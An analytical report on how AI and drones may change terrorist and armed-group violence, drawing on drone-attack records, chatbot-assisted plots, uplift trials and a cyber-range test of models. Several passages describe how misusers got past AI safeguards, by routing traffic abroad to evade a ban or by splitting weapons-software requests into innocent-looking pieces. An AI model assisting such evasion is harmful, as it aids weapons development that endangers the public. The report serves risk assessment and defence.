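The attempt rate is how often groups try to carry out an attack, the success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and severity is the harm that a successful attack does. With invented numbers, suppose that groups make 10 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success kills 200 people. The expected harm is 10 × 0.05 × 200, or 100 deaths a year. Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the result:

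| | Attempts a year | Success rate | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 5% | 200 | 100 | 40% |
| Twice the attempts | 20 | 5% | 200 | 200 | 64% |
| Twice the success rate | 10 | 10% | 200 | 200 | 65% |
| Twice the severity | 10 | 5% | 400 | 200 | 40% |

The last column assumes that the attempts are independent. Doubling the attempts and doubling the severity produce the same average, but can look very different to a government. If attempts double, successful attacks become more frequent but no more severe. If severity doubles, six years in ten still pass without a successful attack, and a government might wrongly conclude that the danger has not grown.

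The remedies differ too. If there are more attempts, the remedies are detective work, monitoring by AI companies for customers who are planning violence, and efforts to reduce people's reasons for attacking. If attacks become more severe, the remedies are tighter control of explosives and toxic materials, and hospitals that can treat many casualties at once. Guards, barriers and jammers mainly lower the success rate.

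The model's results depend on the assumption that one number can change while the others stay the same. Suppose that AI advice attracts 10 extra attackers a year, all beginners who succeed only 1% of the time. Attempts would double, but expected deaths would rise from 100 to 120, rather than to the 200 expected if the success rate stayed the same. The beginners might also occupy the police and make it easier for experienced attackers to succeed, which would raise expected deaths above 120.

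Kempkey and colleagues estimate only the direction of each change, and all their estimates assume that capable AI reaches these groups. They expect fighters who learn new tactics in war zones to raise the success rate but not the number of attempts, because experience improves an attack without giving anyone a new reason to attempt one. They think AI help with planning could raise both attempts and successes, since a plotter could ask questions without exposing the plan to another person. AI might also help separate groups find and work with each other, which could raise all three numbers, but Kempkey and colleagues are least confident in this idea because it has no precedent.

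Kempkey and colleagues are more cautious about the severity of attacks. An AI adviser can't buy materials, build a device or carry it past a guard, and they observe that bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades without producing a surge in sophisticated attacks. They expect this physical barrier to weaken if AI agents learn to handle purchases or operate laboratory equipment.

### Why drones have not made weak armies strong

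Critics of the sceptics reply that cheap weapons do not make a weak force strong. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) tests three claims against the wars in Libya and Syria and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. The claims are that drones favour the attacker because air defences struggle to stop them, that they narrow the gap between strong and weak forces, and that they make close combat unnecessary.

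They reject all three. In their account, air warfare is a contest in which each side tries to find the other while staying hidden. Drones don't end this contest, because air defences can shoot them down and electronic warfare can disrupt them. Using them well takes radar, jamming equipment, secure communications and skilled crews, which weak forces usually lack. Troops on the ground can also hide from drones, so armies still have to fight at close range.

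Azerbaijan was the stronger side when it defeated Armenia in 2020, a victory many observers credited to drones. Turkey supplied Azerbaijan with drones, jamming units and experienced personnel. Armenia had only a modest fleet of drones and turned to ballistic missiles as a last resort, which would be surprising if drones were especially suited to weaker forces. In the decisive battle, for the city of Shusha, about 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines and then fought in the streets. Fog kept Azerbaijani drones from destroying Armenian armour.

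This is good evidence against the idea that drones make weak and strong armies more equal. Gilli and Gilli (2016) had already argued in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare* that the cost of supporting systems and the need for experience would keep many countries from using drones effectively. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites Amos Fox, who takes a similar view of the war in Ukraine and points out that drones cannot take or hold territory, or protect the people who live there.

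The evidence from Calcara and colleagues applies less to terrorism. They studied large drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms and stay in the air for many hours, and they limit their conclusions to the drones of that time. Small drones need no runway and much less support. A terrorist group also doesn't have to hold ground or defeat an air force, and the contest between hiding and finding matters less when the group attacks a place without air defences, such as a street market.

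Autonomy also weakens parts of the reply. A drone that chooses its own targets needs no pilot or radio link, so a group using one has less need for trained crews and secure communications. The group still needs people who can find out where a target will be, handle explosives safely and launch the drone without being caught.

Kempkey and colleagues call such knowledge tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and can't easily get it from a manual. They cite Thomas Hegghammer's research on Western jihadists who went to fight abroad. At most one in nine returned to take part in a plot at home, but plots that included these veterans were more likely to cause deaths. This fits the view that experience raises the success rate, although the people who chose to fight abroad may already have been more determined.

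### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example of a group that had money and scientists but still fell far short of its aims. According to GCSP, it pursued chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in the early 1990s. Masami Tsuchiya, a member with a master's degree in chemistry, used library books and his university training to work out how to make the nerve agent sarin. In 1995 the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and injuring 5,000, by O'Neill and his colleagues' count.

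O'Neill and his colleagues see this case as a warning about what a few people with the right knowledge can do, and draw a parallel with AI programmers. Critics of the sceptics can reply that a nerve agent attack on a crowded subway killed fewer people than many ordinary bombings have. Knowing how to make weapons did not solve the cult's problems in producing and delivering them. Its sarin became less pure when it tried to make more, and its biological weapons programme was even less effective.

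The sarin case is a better guide to chemical and biological weapons than to autonomous drones. Sarin lost quality as production grew, but a recognition program can be copied without losing quality. If a skilled member of one group, or a stranger on the internet, writes software that works, other groups can use it without repeating the work. They still have to make or buy each drone and explosive, and the police are more likely to notice a group that prepares hundreds of them.

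## Records of armed groups' drones and attackers' use of AI

Researchers know much more about armed groups' drones than about their use of AI. A drone attack leaves wreckage and often a video, whereas a chatbot conversation usually becomes public only if police seize the attacker's phone or the chatbot company discloses it.

### The spread of armed drones

The Islamic State group and al-Qaeda began arming shop-bought drones in the mid-2010s, according to *On the Horizon*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. They also used them for surveillance and propaganda. Braun's *Miniature Menace* quotes General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, as saying that 70 drones nearly halted Iraqi forces for a day in early 2017. Thomas said that 12 of them were overhead at one point and that the only defence was rifles and other small arms. The number in the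 air at once is a better measure of the Islamic State group's strength than the day's total, because each drone in the air needed a pilot.

Many more groups now have armed drones. ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, reports in *What's driving conflict today* (2025) that 469 non-state armed groups had attacked with drones at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. In this total, a gang that dropped one grenade counts the same as a movement with hundreds of long-range drones.

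State support accounts for much of that difference. In *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, Kerry Chávez and Ori Swed compared 998 armed groups active between 1995 and 2019 and found that Iranian sponsorship was a significant factor in which groups adopted drones. Iran has spent four decades training, arming and paying its allies, including Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen. In January 2024 a drone killed three American service members in Jordan. Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots* attributes the attack to a non-state group and calls these the first recorded American deaths from an enemy drone. This attack and the strike on the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq show what armed groups can do with state support.

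*How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Middle East and North Africa account for more than 90% of drone attacks by non-state groups. But drones are also spreading elsewhere. ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 drone attacks by insurgents in Africa in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before. Two groups in Mali, the jihadist coalition JNIM and the separatist Azawad Liberation Front, carried out more than half of them. In Somalia, al-Shabaab and the local branch of the Islamic State are working with the Houthis to develop drones, so groups can now learn from one another as well as from states.

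### Counting cartel drones

The best-known increase is in Mexico, where the army counted 5 drone attacks by criminal groups in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to CSIS's *Illicit Innovation*, by Henry Ziemer. The last figure may cover more than six months. CBS News' *Drug cartels are sharply increasing use of bomb-dropping drones* (2023) gives it as the total for the year so far, and ABC News' *Mexican army acknowledges some of its soldiers have been killed* dates the announcement to August and says its casualty figures covered seven and a half months. The annual rate would be 520 if the 260 attacks took place over six months and 416 if they took place over seven and a half, a large increase on 2022 in either case.

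It is also unclear whether the army's 260 includes bombs that troops recovered, because the army published the figure together with a total of 556 improvised bombs of all kinds "found" that year. The defence secretary said that the devices often failed to explode.

Researchers who work from public reports have counted far fewer attacks. *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, 2026) counts 221 incidents, according to Small Wars Journal's summary. Håvard Haugstvedt documented 44 between 2017 and 2024, according to Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026). ACLED has recorded about 670 across Latin America since 2018, more than 72% of them since January 2025, according to Greater Belize Media's *Drones Are Becoming Organized Crime’s Weapon of Choice Across Latin America* (2026).

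| Who counted | Place and period | Drone incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican army | Mexico, 2020 to mid-2023 | 605 |
| Doctor and colleagues | Mexico, 2021 to 2025 | 221 |
| Haugstvedt | Mexican cartels, 2017 to 2024 | 44 |
| ACLED | Latin America, 2018 to August 2026 | about 670 |

These figures can't all measure the same thing. Fewer than 190 of ACLED's events happened before 2025 across a whole region, yet the Mexican army had counted 605 in Mexico alone by August 2023. Soldiers learn of attacks that newspapers don't report, and even the army may miss many. People in parts of the western state of Michoacán told reporters that drones dropped bombs there almost every day.

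Colombia's figures differ in the same way. According to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026), ACLED recorded 1 attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry recorded none, 61 and 333 in the same years. Both counts rose steeply, so the growth is well established, even though nobody knows the true number of attacks to within a factor of two.

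Small changes in one group's record are much less reliable. Doctor and colleagues attribute 28 incidents to La Nueva Familia Michoacana: 6 in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 2 in 2025. Fifteen of them happened within 72 hours in March 2024, so a single offensive makes up more than half of the cartel's record. The fall in 2025 doesn't show that the cartel has given up drones. For 136 of the 221 incidents in Mexico, nobody has identified the group responsible.

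### Whom the cartels attack

Most cartel drones drop grenades or homemade bombs, and most attacks kill nobody. Doctor and colleagues counted 221 incidents, of which 27 were fatal, and 77 people died in them. Ziemer writes that guns kill far more people than drones in both Mexico and Colombia, and that groups use drones largely to frighten people. Drone attacks also cause harm that death counts don't measure. In 2023 about 600 people reportedly left the town of Nuevo Caracol, in the Mexican state of Guerrero, because of repeated drone attacks.

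Haugstvedt found that cartels attack civilians and private property far more often than the Islamic State or the Houthis do. He reads the attacks on farming communities as messages about who controls the territory, and thinks the videos cartels circulate matter almost as much as the explosives. Doctor and colleagues likewise found that the victims were usually civilians, community defence forces and rival gangs. Attacks on police and soldiers were less common but seemed to be increasing.

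In rural Mexico, drones deepen the asymmetry between armed groups and civilians more than that between armed groups and the state. A rich cartel is usually the stronger side there, and the villagers have no air defences. Sceptics, by contrast, often describe cheap drones as a weapon of the weak against the strong.

Cartels have also begun to defend themselves against drones. Ziemer describes a photograph of a member of a Sinaloa Cartel faction carrying a jammer that sells for about $100,000. Jammers give rival gangs a reason to want drones that need no radio link, and the Jalisco New Generation Cartel has experimented with one kind, which the pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable.

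### Whether any group has used an autonomous weapon

A fibre-optic cable keeps a person in control of the drone. An ordinary shop-bought drone has software that keeps it level and can fly it home, but a person watches the screen and decides when to release the bomb. The rise in armed groups' drone attacks is therefore not evidence that they are using AI more.

These records contain no case of a non-state armed group using a weapon that chose its own target. The Kargu-2 in Libya belonged to forces allied with a government, and the evidence that it attacked on its own is poor. Fishman predicted in March 2026 that terrorist attacks with autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons were inevitable and would probably happen "within the next few years".

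One of these databases could already contain an autonomous attack without anyone knowing, because people who see a drone explode can't tell whether it had a pilot. But the databases probably don't contain many, because a drone that picks its own targets needs an onboard computer and recognition software. Investigators could find these in a captured drone, as the Ukrainians did in Zaporizhzhia, and Mexican authorities have been seizing cartel drones since 2017.

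Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has so far spread from war zones to armed groups. In one of their examples, people linked to Mexican cartels reportedly enlisted in Ukraine's International Legion. Ziemer's *The Future of Criminal Drone Use in Latin America* (2025) cites a report by the news outlet Intelligence Online that a joint Ukrainian and Mexican investigation had found several such recruits, who wanted experience with armed drones. Another example is Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian rebel group that led the overthrow of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Ukraine reportedly sent it about 20 experienced operators and about 150 drones flown through a video headset.

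These examples show that skills can spread from one conflict to another, but not that they made much difference. Kempkey and colleagues point out that cartel drone attacks had multiplied before anyone reported the infiltration of the legion. The Syrian group had been making its own drones since 2019, and Ukraine's help played only a modest role, according to the same reports that described it. Cartels can also learn a good deal at home, and the Mexican defence secretary said in 2023 that they were making their bombs from internet tutorials.

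The other half of the conclusion, that knowledge of AI has not spread from war zones, is based on the lack of any known case. It is probably right about war zones. The Ukrainian units that let drones coordinate an attack had been doing so for only about a year by September 2025, and a veteran can take home piloting skills more easily than a trained recognition program. But armed groups can also get AI outside war zones by downloading an open-weight model or subscribing to a chatbot, as several attackers and at least one group of weapon builders have done.

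### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while preparing the attack. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information that was already public and had warned him against illegal activity. Police did not establish that he needed the answers, and he was a special forces soldier with many years of service.

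In May 2025 Guy Bartkus set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors charged another man with supplying him with chemicals, and said the two had experimented together at Bartkus's house months earlier. The public evidence does not show how much the chatbot contributed compared with the other man.

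Broekaert and Webber (2025) include these two cases in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reports further incidents and foiled plots in countries including Canada, Israel and Finland. Kempkey and colleagues reviewed the same evidence and found little sign that AI had produced better results than older methods would have.

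Some cases count as uses of AI only on a loose definition. The man who killed 14 people with a truck in New Orleans on 1 January 2025 appears in these lists partly because he had scouted the area with smart glasses, as Broekaert and Clarke describe. Smart glasses may contain an AI assistant, but filming a street with them requires only the camera.

An earlier British case suggests that a chatbot can give an attacker encouragement rather than knowledge. Jaswant Singh Chail told an AI "girlfriend" about his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth, and police arrested him at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. He did not need technical advice to use a crossbow. A search engine could not have replaced the chatbot, but a sympathetic stranger online might have.

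In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (2025, quoted by Kempkey and colleagues), David Wells, who studies terrorists' use of technology, found that no public case seemed to show AI that generates text, images and sound providing a capability that would have been hard to get in other ways. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), a 2026 report by Juelich concludes that AI may already give terrorists some help, but only in planning attacks and solving problems that arise along the way.

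### Propaganda and recruitment

Terrorist groups have used AI more for propaganda than for attacks. The Middle East Media Research Institute, which monitors jihadist media, collected three years of examples from groups including the Islamic State, al-Qaeda, Hezbollah, the Houthis and Hamas. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) reports that the institute found groups turning existing texts into audio and making posters, music videos and films that glorify their leaders.

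It is much harder to show that this material recruits anyone. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article in the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) accept that AI makes propaganda faster and cheaper to produce and translate. But they argue that people notice only a little of what they see, filter it through what they already believe, and usually become terrorists through contact with other people. AI also lets everyone else flood the internet with material, so a group's videos compete with far more content for the same attention. They report that studies have yet to find terrorists using AI to aim tailored messages at susceptible individuals.

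Using AI may even damage a group's authority. Jihadist movements rely on religious texts and scholars, and their supporters may not accept a machine as a source of guidance. But the English-language magazine of the Islamic State's Khorasan branch has encouraged readers to use AI tools, so at least some propagandists think the benefits outweigh this risk.

Glazzard and colleagues expect terrorists to be slower to adopt AI for attacks than for communication. They say terrorists have taken up newspapers, television and social media early but have preferred cheap, familiar weapons. Their example is the Provisional IRA's use in bombs of a Swiss pocket timer that reminded motorists when their parking would expire. They also note that President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks in 2009, but that nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organisation. CSIS's *Artificial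 Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly expects AI's effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

Fishman's own experience suggests that slow adoption is not very reassuring. In 2007 he and his colleagues at the Combating Terrorism Center wondered why al-Qaeda still preferred old web forums to social media. Three years later its supporters were moving to social media in earnest. The failed prediction about cyberattacks is a reason to doubt warnings about AI, while the late move to social media is a reason to take them seriously. Neither case closely resembles AI. Cyberattacks, for example, used to require rare skills, whereas anybody can question a chatbot.

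### Weapons software written with Claude

The most detailed evidence of AI in weapons work outside a regular army comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes six cases of people using Claude for work on conventional weapons, two of which bear directly on non-state groups.

In the first, a team in Russia set out to build a swarm of small attack drones. From mid-May 2026 it used Claude to write and test much of the software, including the parts that would let the drones coordinate, steer themselves into a target and decide when to explode. Anthropic says the design allowed the drones to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without human approval. The team trained recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine that it had sorted into enemy and friendly. It got round Anthropic's ban on users in Russia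 by routing its traffic through rented servers abroad.

Anthropic judges that the developers were probably a small group of freelancers who did both civilian and military work, rather than a Russian state entity. It also believes they had ties to a regional university with a research centre associated with the Russian Academy of Sciences. The developers claimed to have received money from the defence ministry and two other state-backed bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. The state may therefore have paid for the work without running it. Either way, these engineers were apparently building for one side in a war between armies, so their case is weak evidence of what an insurgent group could do.

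The swarm also seems to have been some way from being ready for use. The team tested its software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that any of the drones flew. The design is good evidence that a few freelancers can now attempt a fully autonomous weapon, but not that they could have made one that worked against jamming, camouflage and bad weather.

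The second case is closer to the sceptics' fear. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for a rocket and two kinds of missile. It ran several copies at once and gave each a job, such as writing code, doing research or checking another copy's work. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests, partly because the group hid its purpose and split the work into innocent-looking pieces. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and the group asked Claude why within hours.

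The Houthis control much of northern Yemen, but Anthropic does not name them or any other organisation. If the builders belonged to an armed group, this would be the best documented case of such a group using AI to develop an advanced weapon. The case also supports the critics of the sceptics, since the builders already had hardware and expertise, yet their rocket seems to have failed. But one failed test is weak evidence, because early rockets often fail and engineers learn from the failures.

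Anthropic did not measure how far either group would have got without Claude. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, telling Reuters that a year earlier the models "just wouldn’t be as good" at improving drone or missile software. Neither group used the company's most capable models. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to them, but the Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that run without Claude.

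### Cases that never reach the records

These records can establish that an attacker or a group used AI, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens or how much it matters. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical misuse. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gives no figures for how much misuse it detects overall. News coverage also skews the list of plots, because an attacker's use of ChatGPT makes headlines, while few reporters would mention the use of a search engine.

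The number of plots that involve AI would rise even if AI made no difference. Suppose police uncover 100 plots every year, and the share of plotters who use a chatbot rises from 10% to 50% simply because chatbots have become popular. The number of plots involving AI would rise from 10 to 50, although the total number of plots stayed the same. More than a billion people now use AI, so some increase of this kind is almost certain.

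ASIS International reports that European Union member states recorded 45 completed, foiled and failed attacks in 2025, down 22% from 58 in 2024. Most involved lone actors or small cells using simple methods. The total fell in the same year that researchers saw AI-assisted plots surge. Arrests for terrorism rose from 449 to 486, so the police may have stopped more people before they had a plot to count. The numbers are too small to prove that AI had no effect, but the fall is evidence against the idea that chatbots had already produced a wave of new attackers in Europe.

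Investigators can't tell from a chat log whether AI helped a particular attacker, because the log doesn't show what he would have found through an ordinary web search. Researchers can compare the two in trials that give some novices a chatbot and others only the internet, though under artificial conditions.

The records leave out some cases, which could bias them in either direction. Someone who gives up after a chatbot refuses to answer will probably never come to anyone's attention, nor will someone whose device fails because the chatbot gave him bad advice. Leaving out these failures makes AI look more useful to attackers than it is. But a careful attacker might hide his use of AI by deleting his conversations or running an open-weight model on his own computer. Anthropic could read what the Yemeni builders asked because they used its service. If they had run their own model, no company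 would have had conversations to examine or accounts to ban.

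## Trials and tests of how much AI adds to an attacker's ability

To measure uplift, or what a person gains from AI beyond other available tools, researchers need a comparison group. If 30 of 100 novices succeed at a hard task with a chatbot, and 28 of another 100 succeed at the same task with only the internet, the chatbot accounts for about 2 of the 30 successes. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random, because those who volunteer for the chatbot might already be better with computers.

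Researchers often report the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, which here is 1.07. This ratio can mislead when success is rare. If AI raised the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, the ratio would be 4, but 996 people in 1,000 would still fail.

Other tests have no human participants. Researchers give an AI model a job, such as breaking into a computer network, and record whether it succeeds. This measures the model's ability, but not how much it adds to an attacker's. A professional hacker who could do the job anyway saves only time and money. A novice could gain far more, if he can get hold of the model and direct it.

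### Novices in a biology laboratory

The largest public trial of AI help with laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading AI models without their usual filters for dangerous questions. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

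Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial found no significant difference, but it could easily have missed a real one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

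The secondary results lean slightly in AI's favour. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%), but that comparison is weaker because it excludes those who dropped out. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked.

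Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main analysis, which they had registered in advance. In the expected-harm model, a success rate 1.42 times as high would raise expected harm by 42%, but finishing a laboratory exercise falls far short of carrying out an attack.

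AI may have helped so little because novices could not tell its good answers from its bad ones. In one task the models often gave wrong answers, and participants with AI chose the right materials no more often than those without it. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which makes sense for work learned by watching others.

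The trial doesn't set an upper limit on the danger. Participants did not have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory, so it didn't test whether AI would help with either. It also provides little evidence about trained people. A chemist like the one in Aum Shinrikyo could spot a wrong answer that would mislead a student, though he would also need less help.

The trial used models that are now old. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. No published laboratory trial seems to have repeated the experiment with the much stronger models of late 2026. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. That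 precaution is consistent with the trial, which could not rule out such help either.

### Biology on a computer

Novices gained much more from AI when they could do the whole task on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biological security. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had results from experts using the internet for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

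The figure of 4.16 is not directly comparable with Hong and colleagues' 0.79 or 1.42, because answering questions accurately is different from finishing an experiment. But the contrast is large, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, reasonably concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The review also reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a live virus. That is worrying, although a novice in a laboratory needs more than accurate guidance.

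Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. The novices were not making full use of the models' abilities, and an attacker who let a model work alone would avoid that problem.

### An AI model against a simulated company

Network attacks are the clearest case of AI working alone. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that examines advanced models, reports one test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built. The designers planted a weak route for the models to find in the institute's earlier networks, but planted none in this one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute built the network with a security firm and that Britain's National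 Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of reliability under these conditions. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would succeed in every run in fewer than one in 20 sets of 12 runs. The institute also reports that both Astra models did original security research, forming and testing their own ideas, which it had not seen in its networks before. According to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the British AI minister said nobody had expected a model to solve the test until 2027.

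Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that made the attack easier. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it, and 15 hours is a long time to go unnoticed in a company that has one. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, though it did not give them passwords. The models in effect started with a foothold in the network, so the test does not show that they could have got in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately.

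Other conditions made the attack easier in some ways and harder in others. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. They had no internet access. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes what the models can do, but they might succeed less often against a defended company.

An ordinary customer gets a more restricted model. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. However, the attempts are unlikely to be independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

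Nobody has reported how human hackers would do against Zero Energy, so the test can't show how much a skilled attacker would gain from AI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a separate test on real software and hardware, in which the model succeeded in 63% of attempts at easy challenges and 39% at hard ones, but solved none of the "elite" challenges.

### Why the two kinds of result differ

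An AI agent attacking a network types a command itself, reads the error message and tries something else within seconds, usually losing almost nothing. A novice in a laboratory has to do the work by hand, and a mistake may become visible only days later. The AI has only the information the novice gives it, and 40% of the participants who had AI never uploaded a picture.

People can copy a digital attack or a drone's recognition software, but not a novice's skill at keeping cells alive. A copied attack may still fail against a target with different weaknesses.

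But the physical barrier doesn't explain the whole contrast, because the network test used models more than a year newer than most of those in the laboratory trial. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had completed even the institute's earlier simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. A network test in the summer of 2025 would probably have given reassuring results too. Zhang and colleagues' study is better evidence that the medium matters, since it concerned biology and appeared in the same month as the laboratory trial.

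The laboratory result is therefore no reason to worry less about hacking, nor does the network result show that AI can guide a beginner through dangerous laboratory work. A homemade autonomous drone involves both kinds of barrier, and neither experiment tested the physical work of building, arming and launching one.

The two barriers also protect against different harms. Breaking into a company's network does not by itself kill anyone. To cause deaths, a terrorist has to reach a system that controls something dangerous and know what to do with it. Zero Energy simulated the office network of a research company, not a system of this kind.

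There are early signs that the physical barrier could weaken. The September review reports that AI agents did better than the median expert on laboratory automation tasks, though a group would still need access to an automated laboratory.

### How soon others may have the same ability

OpenAI can restrict GPT-6.2 Astra and ban people who misuse it, but nobody can do either with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore a rough guide to how long such controls can remain effective. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the research group's October 2026 finding that the best open-weight model at hacking, the Chinese model GLM-5.3, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

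The AI Security Institute had measured the gap itself in mid-2026, as it explains in AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Who measured | Open-weight models | Kind of test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Released January to September 2025 | Internal evaluations | 6 to 10 months |
| AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months |
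| AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Combined hacking score | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI and the institute used different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap narrowed and then widened. The figures do suggest that open-weight models are further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, though the institute regards its evidence on long attacks as weaker. In the institute's 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading closed model up to step 11 and then stalled.

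OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the gap stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model will match its hacking ability in May or June 2027. This is an extrapolation, and the institute warns that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in 2026. When open-weight models catch up, few safeguards will limit their misuse. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

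A gap between benchmark scores doesn't measure how long a terrorist group needs to mount an attack. Some groups could act sooner, because many targets are much easier than Zero Energy and older models may be good enough to attack them. The NCSC reports that attackers buy access to AI models from illegal resellers, so they don't always have to wait for an open-weight copy.

Most groups would probably need longer. They would have to pay for powerful computers, set up the software that lets a model act as an agent, choose a target and find a way in, which the setup error partly did for the models in the test. A group limited to home computers faces a further delay, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware took up to a year to match the best ones. Many terrorists also have little interest in hacking, because simpler attacks get them the deaths and publicity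 they want. Meanwhile, defenders have time to fix the weaknesses the newest models can find.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do, and they often get the best models first. OpenAI reserves a less restricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra for approved security specialists. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says AI lets people find and fix weaknesses faster than ever. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in one month.

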